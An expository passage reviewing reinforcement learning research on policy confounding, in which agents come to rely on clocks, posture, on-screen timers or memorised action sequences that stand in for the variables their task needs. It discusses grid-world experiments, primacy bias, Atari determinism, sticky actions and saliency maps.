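The last factor describes the physics, including the real effect of posture, and is the same under every policy. The factor $P^{\pi}(w \mid q)$ describes how everything else is distributed given posture, which can change with the policy. Only the predictive value that posture gets from this factor is spurious. In Watch the Time, by contrast, the clock has no effect on rewards or movement, so all of its predictive value comes from its correlation with location.

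Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, used demonstrations to train a robot arm to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high. With camera images and its own pose as inputs, the arm succeeded in all 30 trials at that height but in none at 72 or 90 cm. When the researchers shifted the pose reading to compensate for the new table height, it succeeded every time. The arm's pose had stood in for the table's position. As with Zhang and An's robot, the correlation came from the demonstrations.

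Posture can still be a better guide than time when something disturbs a movement. *Learning to Move in Rhythm* (2025) compares controllers that follow a timed path with a learned policy that uses only the state of the system. In one test, the researchers shifted the time reference by half a cycle. A timed controller with error correction took a while to rejoin the movement, but the shift did not affect the learned policy.

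### What breaks each feature

The table applies when training has a fixed start and deterministic dynamics, and when the changes affect the agent's usual route. A changed policy means the agent has reached its current state through actions its trained policy would not have chosen.

| Change | Clock | Full record of actions | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|
| New start state | Fails, because the same step number now corresponds to a different state | Fails, because the same actions lead somewhere else | Works if the posture still occurs in its usual surroundings |
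| Delay | Fails, because the count runs ahead of the agent's progress | Fails if the record includes actions that had no effect | Works if the body and its surroundings both pause |
| Changed dynamics | Fails, because the same number of steps leads somewhere else | Fails, because the same actions have different effects | Still describes the body, but may predict the next state wrongly |
| Changed policy | Fails, because different actions have filled the same number of steps | Works, though a record of only the last few actions may fail | Still affects the next state, but may no longer indicate location |

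### When time belongs to the state

Using a clock is not always a bad habit. Pardo and colleagues show that if a task ends after a fixed number of steps, the remaining time is part of the state. Their simplest example, the Last Moment problem, has two states. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and each further step there costs 1. If it jumps with $k$ steps left, counting the jump itself, its return from then on is

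$$1 - (k - 1) = 2 - k.$$

The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump, which earns 1. Jumping one step earlier earns 0, and jumping any earlier loses reward. An agent that can't tell the time sees the same state A throughout, and in episodes of three or more steps it can do no better than stay there. If the time limit never varies, an agent can use elapsed time as well as remaining time to decide when to jump.

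An agent can also need the time during learning even when its final policy doesn't. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on a grid with two goals and a limit of three steps. The best policy is to head for a goal only if it is close enough, which an agent can judge from its starting cell. But an agent that wasn't given the time during training learned to head for goals it couldn't reach. Its estimates mixed cases where there was time to continue with cases where the episode was about to end.

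A time limit may exist only to make training convenient, in which case the agent shouldn't plan around it. Pardo and colleagues let a simulated one-legged hopper observe the remaining time, and it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. This is the right behaviour if the task really ends there, but the hopper would fall if the episode continued. For tasks without a real limit, they recommend estimating the rewards that would have followed the cut-off, so that the agent doesn't treat it as the end.

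Rewards can depend on time in other ways. *About Time* (2025) studies tasks in which rewards depend on how long the agent waits. In *ASAP* (2025), a humanoid robot learns to imitate a recorded motion and receives a variable that runs from 0 at the start of the motion to 1 at the end. The variable specifies which part of the motion to imitate, so it is part of the task.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured how much a clock can help agents that have 32 steps to find and pick up a ball in a small grid they can only partly see. The reward for success fell with time. On new maps, a network without memory succeeded in 65.1% of episodes, and one of about the same size that also received the step number succeeded in 91.7%. The clock can't have been standing in for memorised locations, because the maps were new.

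Reveron-Fonseca suggests that giving the agent the time improved its value estimates during training, but did not test a reward that stayed constant over time. Alternatively, the clock may have let the network act differently when the same view appeared twice.

A clock can also be both a necessary part of the state and a proxy for location in the same task. If Watch the Time had a step limit, the agent might need the remaining time to decide whether to take a shortcut across pink cells. Time would then belong to every minimal Markov representation, so it would not be superfluous. But the clock would still indicate the agent's location on its usual route, so a designer who provided it because of the step limit would also make it possible for the agent to use it as a proxy for location.

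## Experiments in small grid worlds

The theory does not settle whether a trained network actually loses a variable that its task requires. Suau and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds: the Frozen T-Maze and two simpler ones, Key2Door and Diversion. Each has a training version and an evaluation version that takes the agent off its usual path.

### Key2Door and Diversion

Key2Door is a corridor with a key at the left end and a door at the right end. The agent must collect the key and then open the door in as few steps as possible. It observes its location but not whether it has the key, so it must remember picking it up. In training, every episode starts at the left end. Once the agent has learned the direct route, it always has the key by the third cell, so from there on its location is as informative as its memory. In the evaluation version, the agent starts in the second-to-last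 cell without the key. It should go back for the key, but an agent that relies on location walks on to the door.

Diversion has two rows and seven columns. The agent observes eight bits, seven for its column and one for its row. The best route to the goal stays in the top row, so the row bit never changes along it. In the evaluation version, a diversion sign halfway along forces the agent into the bottom row, where the column is no longer enough to predict the reward.

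Diversion rules out poor memory as an explanation for failure, because the agent observes everything it needs at every step. In the T-Maze and Key2Door, a failure could be due to poor memory, since neural networks often struggle to use information from many steps ago. To fail in Diversion, the agent would have to ignore part of what it currently sees. The variable it ignores is also constant along its path, so Diversion tests the formal definition in the case where the term "confounding" fits least well.

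In his 2025 follow-up, Suau removed the memory requirement from Key2Door too, by adding a bit that shows whether the agent has the key. The cells are numbered 0 to 6, training starts in cell 2, and evaluation starts in cell 6, next to the door.

### PPO and DQN

Suau and colleagues compared two widely used learning methods, the on-policy *proximal policy optimization* (PPO) and the off-policy *deep Q-network* (DQN). The PPO agent took 128 steps with its current policy, trained on them in three passes and then discarded them. DQN estimates each action's *Q-value*, the return that would follow from taking it, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It trained on samples from a replay buffer with room for 100,000 experiences, so it discarded nothing in the first 100,000 steps. The DQN agent began by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions fell steadily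 to zero over 20,000 steps.

Both methods used feedforward networks with two layers of 128 units. Feedforward networks have no memory between steps, so in the mazes that require memory the input was a stack of recent observations. Suau and colleagues chose this design because it makes the learned representation easier to analyse. The remembered signal is part of the input, so a researcher can change it by hand.

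The agents were evaluated in both versions of each maze at intervals during training, and their returns were averaged over 10 runs that differed only in their random seeds.

The learning curves had the same pattern in all three mazes. PPO's returns in the training and evaluation versions rose together at first, but its evaluation return fell once the agent committed to a particular path. DQN still performed optimally in both versions long after it had settled on the best policy. Its return was slightly lower in the evaluation versions only because the shortest path there is longer and each step carries a penalty.

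DQN succeeded in the evaluation versions without having trained with the ice, the new starting cell or the diversion sign. It had the same kind of input as PPO and a network of the same size, so a lack of information or network capacity doesn't explain PPO's failure.

PPO's rise and fall is harder to interpret because the average return fits two explanations. The agent may have learned to cope with the detour and later lost that ability, or it may have reached the right goal by luck while it still acted partly at random. In the T-Maze, an agent that ignores the signal and picks a goal at random is right half the time, but if it always follows its location, it is wrong every time on the ice. Its return would therefore fall as its actions became less random, even if it had never used the signal near the goals.

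Varying the buffer size within DQN isolates the effect of old data better than comparing PPO with DQN, because PPO and DQN also differ in what they estimate and how they explore. Both comparisons support the same conclusion. Suau later suggested that PPO's failure also depended on a rescaling step found in most implementations, so learning from fresh data may not be enough to cause the problem.

The published step penalties also differ. Suau and colleagues give 0.1 for all three mazes, but Suau gives 0.01. In his version of Key2Door, an agent that starts next to the door needs about a dozen moves to fetch the key and return. At 0.1 per move, the penalties would exceed the +1 reward for opening the door, so turning back would be a poor choice. The lower figure is more consistent with the task and with the small gap between DQN's two returns.

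### Swapping the signal

Suau and colleagues acknowledged that a fall in return might have a cause other than policy confounding, so they measured directly how much the PPO agent's policy depended on the signal in the T-Maze. They took the stack of past observations the agent would have in a given cell and made a copy, changing only the signal from green to purple. They then fed both stacks to the policy network and compared the action probabilities.

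To compare them, they used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If $P(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ with the true signal and $Q(a)$ its probability with the swapped one, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and grows as they become more different. Suppose the agent moves up with probability 0.9 and down with probability 0.1 after a green signal. If swapping the signal reverses these probabilities, the divergence is $0.9 \ln 9 + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{1}{9} \approx 1.76$.

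They measured this for every cell except the goals, at four points in training:

- At 0 steps, the signal had almost no influence anywhere. The divergences were on the order of one millionth, as one would expect from an untrained network.
- At 10,000 steps, the signal had a strong influence in the top right cell, close to the goals.
- At 30,000 steps, its influence there had weakened.
- At 100,000 steps, its influence there had disappeared, while its influence in the starting cell had grown. After the first move, the agent ignored the signal and went by its location.

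They also ran the test the other way round, replacing purple with green.

This order fits how the agent learns. Early on, it wanders and reaches the right-hand side after either signal, so it must use the signal there to choose a goal. While its later moves are still partly random, it is more likely to reach the correct goal if it is already on the matching side of the maze. This favors choosing a side earlier, even though other routes are equally short. Once the agent reliably chooses a side in the first cell, the signal is redundant near the goals.

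The swap test is much stronger evidence than the returns because it changes only the signal, so any difference in the output must come from that change. It also recreates the mismatch between signal and path that the ice causes.

However, a low divergence doesn't always mean that the agent is ignoring something important. In the middle of the upper path, moving right may be a good choice after either signal, so even a perfect policy could give a divergence near zero. The cells near the goals are more informative because the best move there depends on the signal. The best evidence that the agent lost something it had learned is therefore that it used the signal in the top right cell and later stopped. The test covers only the policy's output, though, so some inner layer of the network may still respond to the signal.

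Suau repeated the test in all three mazes, averaging over 100 evaluation episodes in the T-Maze. He used a version of PPO trained on Q-values, which is especially prone to the problem. After 100,000 steps, this agent largely ignored the signal outside the starting cell. Its behavior also became more regular, until it always took the top path after green and the bottom path after purple. In Diversion, where the agent has nothing to remember, he compared its action probabilities in the top and bottom rows of each column and found that it had also learned to ignore the row bit after 10,000 steps.

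### How training overwrites what the agent has learned

Suau and colleagues attribute the loss to function approximation, narrowing data and continued training after the agent has settled on a route. To measure how quickly the data narrow in Key2Door, Suau ran policies that chose the best action with different probabilities and counted how often the agent had the key in cell 6, next to the door.

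| Probability of the best action | Has the key in cell 6 | Doesn't have the key in cell 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (random) | 83.2% | 16.8% |
| 0.6 | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| 0.8 | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | less than 0.1% |

The agent mostly stops seeing counterexamples well before its policy is perfect. A successful trip takes about nine moves, so a batch of 128 steps holds about 14 trips. When the agent chooses the best action 80% of the time, most batches will contain no visit to cell 6 without the key.

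The top row of the table shows that even an agent that moves at random has the key in 83% of its visits to cell 6, because it starts much closer to the key than to the door. Much of the correlation between location and key therefore comes from the layout of the task, and the policy strengthens it. The T-Maze is a clearer example of policy confounding, since a random agent's location there gives no information about the signal.

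A lack of counterexamples explains why nothing corrects a mistake, but not how the mistake arises in an agent that already knows better. A model with just two weights, far simpler than the networks in the experiments, illustrates one way. Suppose that the agent in cell 6 moves right with probability

$$p = \sigma(u + vk), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

and otherwise moves left. Here $k$ is 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it doesn't, and $u$ and $v$ are the weights that training adjusts. With $u = -1$ and $v = 2$, the agent moves right 73% of the time with the key and 27% of the time without it, so it has learned the distinction.

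Suppose the agent commits to its usual route and reaches cell 6 only with the key. Each rewarded move to the right raises $u$ and $v$ by the same amount, because $k = 1$. Once both have risen by 2, the agent moves right 99% of the time with the key and would do so 73% of the time without it. Its behaviour without the key has reversed, although it has not been in that situation since committing to the route. The KL divergence between the two cases has fallen from 0.46 to 0.28, and it falls to about 0.05 if both weights rise by another 2.

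In this example, the weight on the key has grown from 2 to 6. The agent's behaviour changed because of the rise in $u$, a general preference for moving right with or without the key. The "forgetting" that Suau and colleagues suspect can therefore happen without the network losing anything it learned about the key. The same process can occur in Diversion, where the row bit is constant, because updates in the top row also alter the weights the agent uses in the bottom row.

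A lookup table has no shared weights, so thousands of visits to cell 6 with the key would leave the entry for cell 6 without the key at 27%. The agent could still have a bad entry for a state it had rarely visited, but visits to other states wouldn't spoil a good one. Suau and colleagues note that methods that merge states in a table normally do so before the agent learns its policy, which avoids the problem. They didn't train an agent with a table, so the contrast between tables and shared weights rests only on argument.

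### What the mazes can establish

The mazes are useful because a researcher can list every variable and work out exactly when the task requires it. In a video game, it may be unclear what information an agent needs, let alone what it has stopped using. The T-Maze has one signal to swap and a known place where it should matter. Together, the returns and the swap test are convincing evidence that ordinary training can produce policy confounding.

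Suau and colleagues chose conditions that favour the effect. Suau writes that the three mazes were "specifically designed to expose the phenomenon". Training episodes start in the same place, moves have predictable results, and the agent keeps training after it has found a good route. The evaluation versions target the exact information that the route makes redundant. For instance, the ice always puts the agent on the wrong path, whereas a random disturbance might often do no harm.

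For the same reason, the size of the fall in return does not indicate how much an agent would lose in a realistic task. Suau and colleagues present the mazes as teaching examples and make no claim about how common policy confounding is elsewhere. They rely on other researchers' work for evidence from more complex environments.

### Primacy bias

Policy confounding usually appears late in training, but Suau and colleagues suggest that it could also occur early and stop an agent from improving. They link this possibility to *primacy bias*, which *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms later learning.

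In their most extreme test, Nikishin and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run with soft actor-critic, an off-policy method. They collected only 100 data points and updated the agent 100,000 times on them before resuming normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new steps.

In a second experiment, Nikishin and colleagues tested whether such agents fail because they collect poor data. An agent that made nine updates per step learned badly. They then gave its replay buffer to a newly initialised agent, which improved rapidly to near-optimal performance. The data were good enough, but the first agent's networks could no longer learn from them. Periodically resetting some or all of the network's layers while keeping the buffer also improved performance across a range of tasks.

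Suau and colleagues hypothesise that policy confounding is one cause. An agent's first data often come from a single random policy, and correlations in those data might lead it to form a representation that is hard to change later. They did not test this hypothesis.

Primacy bias does not closely fit the description of policy confounding. A random policy gives the broadest mix of trajectories for its number of steps, and by their own account broad data protect against policy confounding. A sample of 100 points is small enough that it can contain misleading correlations under any policy. The symptoms also differ, since an agent with policy confounding does well on its usual path and fails off it, whereas an agent with primacy bias does badly in training itself. In the second experiment, a new agent succeeded with data that was also available to the agent that failed, so the difference lay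 in the state of the network.

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues later found another cause in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024). They repeated the first experiment on a simpler task, in which a simulated finger spins an object. They collected 1,000 random samples and made between 25,000 and 100,000 updates before normal training. During these updates, the agents' Q-values rose to extreme levels, even for actions in the data. Overfitting should have made the estimates accurate for those actions, so this result counts against overfitting as the explanation. The agents could still learn afterwards, but those with more initial updates generally took longer to start.

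Hussing and colleagues traced the runaway values to actions missing from the data. The network overestimated the value of these actions, and further updates amplified the error. Keeping the policy close to the recorded actions reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Rescaling the output of the value network's inner layers to a fixed length instead kept the values reasonable, and the agent began to learn as soon as normal training resumed. In this account, as in policy confounding, narrow data contribute to the error, but the error concerns the value of untried actions rather than a variable the agent has stopped using. Runaway values also appeared at arbitrary points in ordinary training, so they were not specific to early experience.

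Researchers now usually treat primacy bias as part of *plasticity loss*, a network's declining ability to learn from new data. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), recent studies focus less on early overfitting and more on causes measurable inside the network, such as units that stop responding and weights that grow too large. *AltNet* (2025) still describes the precise cause as unknown. Researchers have also applied the idea to language models. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain why reinforcement learning on a mixture of problems mainly improves a model's results on the easier ones. In that case, the early experience is the model's original training on text, which happens before the model has a policy that could create the correlations.

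## Evidence from game-playing agents: memorised actions and on-screen timers

Suau and colleagues cite earlier work as evidence from richer environments. This work includes studies of video games, in which memorised actions can earn high scores and some agents seem to rely on an on-screen timer. The main game studies date from 2015 to 2021. Most of the researchers were instead investigating how to tell an agent that has learned a game from one that has learned a single run through it.

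### Why Atari games repeated themselves

The Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, had no hardware source of randomness. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) explains how programmers worked around this. Some games computed pseudo-random numbers from a starting value fixed in the cartridge, drawing a new number on every frame, including during the title screen. People take varying amounts of time to start playing, so each playthrough in effect began from a different number. Other games used the player's actions as a source of randomness.

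The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is an emulator-based platform that researchers have used in hundreds of papers to test agents on Atari 2600 games. It originally started every episode in the same state, and a given sequence of actions nearly always had the same outcome. An agent could therefore earn a high score with an open-loop policy, which is a fixed sequence of actions carried out regardless of what is on screen.

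Hausknecht and Stone tested what happens to such an agent when something disturbs it. They took neural networks from an evolutionary method, which varies networks at random and keeps those that score best. One agent had evolved in fully deterministic games and was known to memorise action sequences. The other had evolved with a 0.5% chance of a random action at each frame. They then ran both agents on 61 games with three kinds of disturbance:

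- Up to 499 idle actions at the start of the game changed the memorising agent's score in every game except *Pitfall*, where it scored zero either way. They also hurt the other agent badly.
- Random actions drastically reduced the memorising agent's scores, even at a rate of one in 200.
- Random repeats of the last action were just as damaging to the memorising agent but had very little effect on the other one.

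The disturbances were introduced after evolution had finished, so the experiment tests only the finished agents. The sharp drop under slight noise is what one would expect from a memorised sequence. But a network that reads the screen could also fail this way if it had only learned to handle the screens on its usual route. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, and it uses evolved networks rather than ones trained with methods like DQN or PPO.

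### The Brute

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe an algorithm that some of them had built to exploit the determinism of the ALE. They call it the Brute, and it contains no neural network. It works as follows:

1. The Brute records everything that has happened since the episode began as a history $h_t = a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \ldots, o_t$, where each $a$ is an action and each $o$ an observation.
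2. It stores every history it has encountered as a node in a tree, along with the reward and the next node that follow each action it has tried there. In a deterministic game, one try is enough to know both.
3. It works backwards from the ends of the tree to calculate the best return it has found from each node.
4. It plays the best sequence found so far, with an occasional random action to look for a better one.

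Machado and colleagues ran the Brute on five games for 50 million frames each. They compared it with DQN and with Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST, which estimates the value of actions as a weighted sum of hand-designed screen features. The Brute had the highest average score in *Asterix* and *Space Invaders*. In *Freeway* it scored 1.1, while the other two methods scored about 32. In an earlier comparison under a different protocol, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

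These scores prove that many Atari games permitted an open-loop shortcut, but not that a trained network used it. DQN could have reached its score in *Asterix* by reading the screen, memorising a route or both, and the Brute's success in the same game can't show which.

Suau and colleagues count the success of memorised sequences in the ALE as early evidence of policy confounding, but the Brute itself is a poor example because it chooses actions from the full history, which no policy can confound. Policy confounding also requires an agent to treat states alike that it should distinguish, and the Brute never treats two histories alike. It has the opposite weakness, because a single frame that differs from those in its tree leaves it with no information about what to do next, even if the screen looks almost the same as one it has seen many times.

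### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues wanted a disturbance that would defeat memorised sequences without making the games harder for agents that respond to the screen. They proposed *sticky actions*. At each frame, the emulator either carries out the action $a$ that the agent has chosen or repeats the action from the previous frame:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1 - \varsigma, \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma. \end{cases}$$

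They set the repeat probability $\varsigma$ to 0.25. If the agent switches to a new action and keeps choosing it, the probability that the old one continues for exactly $k$ more frames is

$$\varsigma^k (1 - \varsigma).$$

(Machado and colleagues print this formula with $\varsigma$ and $1 - \varsigma$ swapped.) The average delay is $\varsigma / (1 - \varsigma)$, or a third of a frame. Agents commonly choose an action only once every four frames, and the emulator draws again at each of those frames until the new action takes effect. The new action therefore never takes effect with probability $0.25^4$, or once in 256 changes of action.

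Each disturbance is slight, but together they make an exact replay practically impossible. The probability that ten changes of action all take effect immediately is $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%, and an episode can contain hundreds of changes.

Sticky actions still let the agent correct itself, which would be harder with random delays of a set length. In *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off the edge. If the agent switches to doing nothing before it lands near the edge, a sticky action will probably stop in time, whereas a random delay would continue the old action until the delay ended, whatever the agent did.

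The table gives average scores over the last 100 training episodes, first without sticky actions and then with them.

| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
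| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

The Brute lost between 62% and all of its score. DQN's results ranged from an 11% loss to a 2% gain. Machado and colleagues conclude that only the Brute's performance fell substantially, although Sarsa(λ) lost nearly a fifth of its score in two games.

Machado and colleagues trained each method afresh with sticky actions, so the two scores in each cell come from different agents. The DQN column shows that DQN can learn a policy about as good when memorising no longer helps, but a DQN network trained on the deterministic game might still have relied on the exact timing of its actions. Testing this would require training a network without sticky actions and then switching them on, which is closer to what Hausknecht and Stone did with their evolved networks.

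The same distinction explains why idle actions at the start of a game disrupted Hausknecht and Stone's memorising agent, while Machado and colleagues warn that methods like the Brute still perform well with them. The game stays deterministic after the idle period, so an agent that experiences the delays during training can learn a separate action sequence for each. Hausknecht and Stone's agent had evolved without any delays.

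Machado and colleagues added sticky actions to a new version of the ALE and recommended them as the standard for both training and evaluation. Gymnasium, a widely used library of reinforcement learning tasks, sets the repeat probability to 0.25 by default in its v5 Atari environments. The probability is zero in the older v4 environments, so an Atari score is hard to interpret without knowing which setting was used.

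### The timer in Sonic

An agent can replay a memorised sequence without using the screen, but an agent that does use the screen may still rely on the wrong part of it. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found signs of this in *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a game in which the player runs and jumps through side-scrolling levels. They trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding them for moving further right, and tested them on 11 levels they had not seen.

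To see what the agents relied on, Song and colleagues made *saliency maps*, pictures of the screen in which colour marks the regions that most affect a network's output. One common method blurs a small patch of the screen, measures how much the output changes and repeats this for every patch. The maps highlighted the scoreboard in the top left corner, which includes a timer, as well as clouds and background textures.

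Song and colleagues followed this up with two experiments. In the first, they trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached the reward of 5,000 at which they normally stopped training. In the second, they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, and the reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40.

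The first result resembles the Brute's. It shows that the scoreboard contains enough information for an agent to do well in training, but not that an agent that sees the whole screen would rely on it. It may also overstate how much information the scoreboard contains, because an agent can make some progress in *Sonic* just by running right and jumping often. Training an agent on a blank screen would have shown how much progress is possible without any information from the screen.

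The second result is better evidence because the agents differed only in whether they could see the scoreboard during training. Those that could see it did worse on new levels, so they had probably come to depend on it somewhat. The effect was modest, at around 10%. The result also concerns new levels, whereas policy confounding predicts failure on new paths through familiar levels. A more direct test would change the time shown to an agent that had already trained with the timer, much as Zhang and An later did with their robot's clock.

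Policy confounding describes the timer much better than the background, although Suau and colleagues describe the policy as the confounder for both. The timer matches the agent's location only if the agent moves through the level at much the same pace every time, so the policy creates that correlation. The game itself shifts the background as the character moves forward, so an agent that stopped, turned back or wandered would still see the background that belongs to its location.

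Song and colleagues' own theory doesn't involve the policy. They define *observational overfitting* as overfitting to features of the observation that vary between levels while the underlying task stays the same. In their model, the agent's observation of state $s$ in level $\theta$ is

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h(f(s), g_\theta(s)),$$

where $f$ produces features that mean the same in every level, $g_\theta$ produces features peculiar to the level, and $h$ combines the two.

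A linear example shows why training may not favour the right features. Suppose the agent sees the state twice, as $W_c s$ in a code that all levels share and as $W_\theta s$ in a code peculiar to one level. Each code preserves all the information in the state, so $W_c^\top W_c = W_\theta^\top W_\theta = I$. If the best action is $Ps$ for some matrix $P$, then on that level every policy of the form

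$$a = \alpha P W_c^\top (W_c s) + (1 - \alpha) P W_\theta^\top (W_\theta s) = Ps$$

is optimal, whatever the value of $\alpha$. In a new level $\theta'$, the second term becomes $(1 - \alpha) P W_\theta^\top W_{\theta'} s$, which is generally wrong. Only a policy with $\alpha = 1$, which ignores the level's own code, is sure to transfer.

Song and colleagues prove that in a one-step version of this problem, gradient descent can't remove the part of the policy that depends on the level's code. In their experiments, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific features. Unlike in the T-Maze, the redundancy here comes from how the level displays the state, and it would remain if the agent acted at random.

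### Value estimates that follow the remaining time

An agent can also track its progress through an episode without a timer on the screen. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) studied this in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, using Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. In one of them, *Ninja*, the agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal that is always to the right.

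They compare two levels whose opening screens call for the same action. The platform, the bombs and the player are in equivalent places, and only the colours and patterns differ. A trained PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. With a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, the value of a state from which the agent will reach the goal in $n$ steps is

$$V = 10\gamma^n \approx 10\,(1 - (1 - \gamma)n),$$

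so it rises in nearly a straight line as the agent approaches the goal. The shorter level therefore has the higher value at the start, but nothing relevant to play on the opening screen reveals which level is shorter. An agent can still predict the value by memorising incidental details, for example that a black background goes with a short level.

Raileanu and Fergus plotted value estimates over a whole run through one *Ninja* level. The estimate rose almost linearly with the step number for a PPO agent trained on 200 levels, but not for one trained on 10,000. They infer that the first agent had memorised how long each level takes.

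A correct estimate should rise, so the rising line isn't in itself a sign of error. The argument depends on the agent being right when the visible scene gives it no legitimate basis for its estimate. The line also doesn't show that the agent counted steps. The agent more likely used the background, which varies slightly along a level and so indicates both the level and how far the agent has come. That correlation holds mainly in the small set of training levels, although the number of steps remaining also depends on the agent's route.

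This could affect the agent's actions, because PPO agents that play from images usually have one network for both the policy and the value function, so features that help to predict the value are also available for choosing actions. Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that those with less accurate value estimates did better on new levels. But more training levels would make values harder to memorise and also help the agent generalise, so this correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

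Their changes to the training method are more informative. They gave the value function its own network and trained the policy network to predict the *advantage* instead of the value. The advantage is how much more return an action is expected to bring than the average from the current state. The advantage estimates showed no clear dependence on the step number. Relative to ordinary PPO, this method scored 162.3 on new levels, against 152.2 for the strongest earlier method they tested. In four games, a variant with separate networks whose policy network still learned to predict value generalised less well. This is good evidence that learning to predict value can harm a policy.

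In a more direct test of the role of time, Raileanu and Fergus trained another network to tell, from the policy network's features, which of two moments in an episode came first. They penalised the policy network for features that made this possible. The score on new levels rose only from 162.3 to 163.7, with a standard deviation of about 6 across runs. Once the policy no longer had to predict value, removing information about the order of events made little difference on average. The separate value network still tracked the remaining time closely. A value function can therefore track time in an agent whose policy generalises well, and its estimates are weak evidence of how the agent chooses its actions.

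### What a highlighted region can show

Song and colleagues became suspicious of the timer after looking at saliency maps, and similar maps appear in many studies of game-playing agents. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers used them and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers. Only three of these claims came with further experimental evidence. One untested claim was that an agent in a racing game recognised the time of day from the background colour and prepared for a new race.

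Making a saliency map involves changing pixels rather than the game itself. Blurring a timer creates an image that the game would never produce, and the network's output may change because the image is strange. Even if the timer does affect the network's output, the map can't show what the agent would do if the timer read 40 seconds instead of 20. Atrey and colleagues therefore changed the game itself, using versions of two Atari games that let them set any part of the game's state. Their agents were trained with A2C, an on-policy method.

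In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Atrey and colleagues tested the well-known claim that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim at it. The saliency maps highlighted the tunnel, but when the bricks were shifted sideways, the highlighting grew weaker for shifts in one direction and stronger for shifts in the other. An agent that had learned to aim at tunnels in general should have responded to the tunnel wherever it was.

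Their second game, *Amidar*, is closer to the question of timers. The player earns points by travelling along every segment of a track while avoiding enemies. In the maps, the displayed score was often as prominent as the player's own figure. Because the game is deterministic, the score can indicate how far the agent has progressed along a familiar route, and Atrey and colleagues considered whether the agent had built a lookup table from score to action. They tested this by changing the displayed score in four ways:

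- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps
- freezing it for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

All four changes altered the agent's total reward, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score over time was almost the same as in the normal game. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. The maps correctly showed that the score influenced the network, but they did not show how much a particular change would affect the agent's play.

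Of all the evidence from games, this comes closest to showing that a trained network depended on an on-screen indicator of progress, but it doesn't establish what the network used the score for. If the agent had looked up its moves by score, freezing the score should have been at least as harmful as scrambling it, because the agent would have kept looking up the same move. Yet Atrey and colleagues single out the resets and random numbers as the changes that degraded performance. The sudden jumps in the digits may instead have disrupted the network's processing of the screen.

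They also tested whether enemies stand out on the maps when they are close to the player. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the relationship was weak and its direction varied from one enemy to another. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect.

### Agents in slightly altered games

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Witty, Lee and colleagues had already used *Amidar* to study what trained agents do in unfamiliar states. They built a copy of the game in which the enemies follow a fixed timetable, and trained an advanced version of DQN on it. In their most striking example, they filled in one segment of track before the game began. The agent therefore started slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell by about a factor of ten.

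They divide the game's states into three groups. *On-policy* states are those the trained agent encounters when it follows its own policy from the start. *Off-policy* states are those it doesn't normally encounter but could reach by acting differently. *Unreachable* states are valid positions that no sequence of actions leads to, such as a board with a segment filled before the player has moved. Only performance in off-policy states corresponds to out-of-trajectory generalization, so the filled-segment example doesn't test it.

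To reach off-policy states, Witty and colleagues let the agent take over midway through games by people or by other trained agents, or made it take 10 or 20 random actions in the middle of its own game. To create unreachable states, they removed or shifted enemies, added or filled in segments, or moved the player's starting position. They measured the reward and the error in the agent's value estimate,

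$$\mathrm{VEE}_\pi(s) = \hat{v}(s) - v_\pi(s),$$

where $\hat{v}(s)$ is the estimate and $v_\pi(s)$ is the return the agent actually goes on to earn. In ordinary games, the errors were small and fell on both sides of zero. In off-policy and unreachable states, the agent consistently overestimated its future reward. The errors were larger and the games shorter in the unreachable states.

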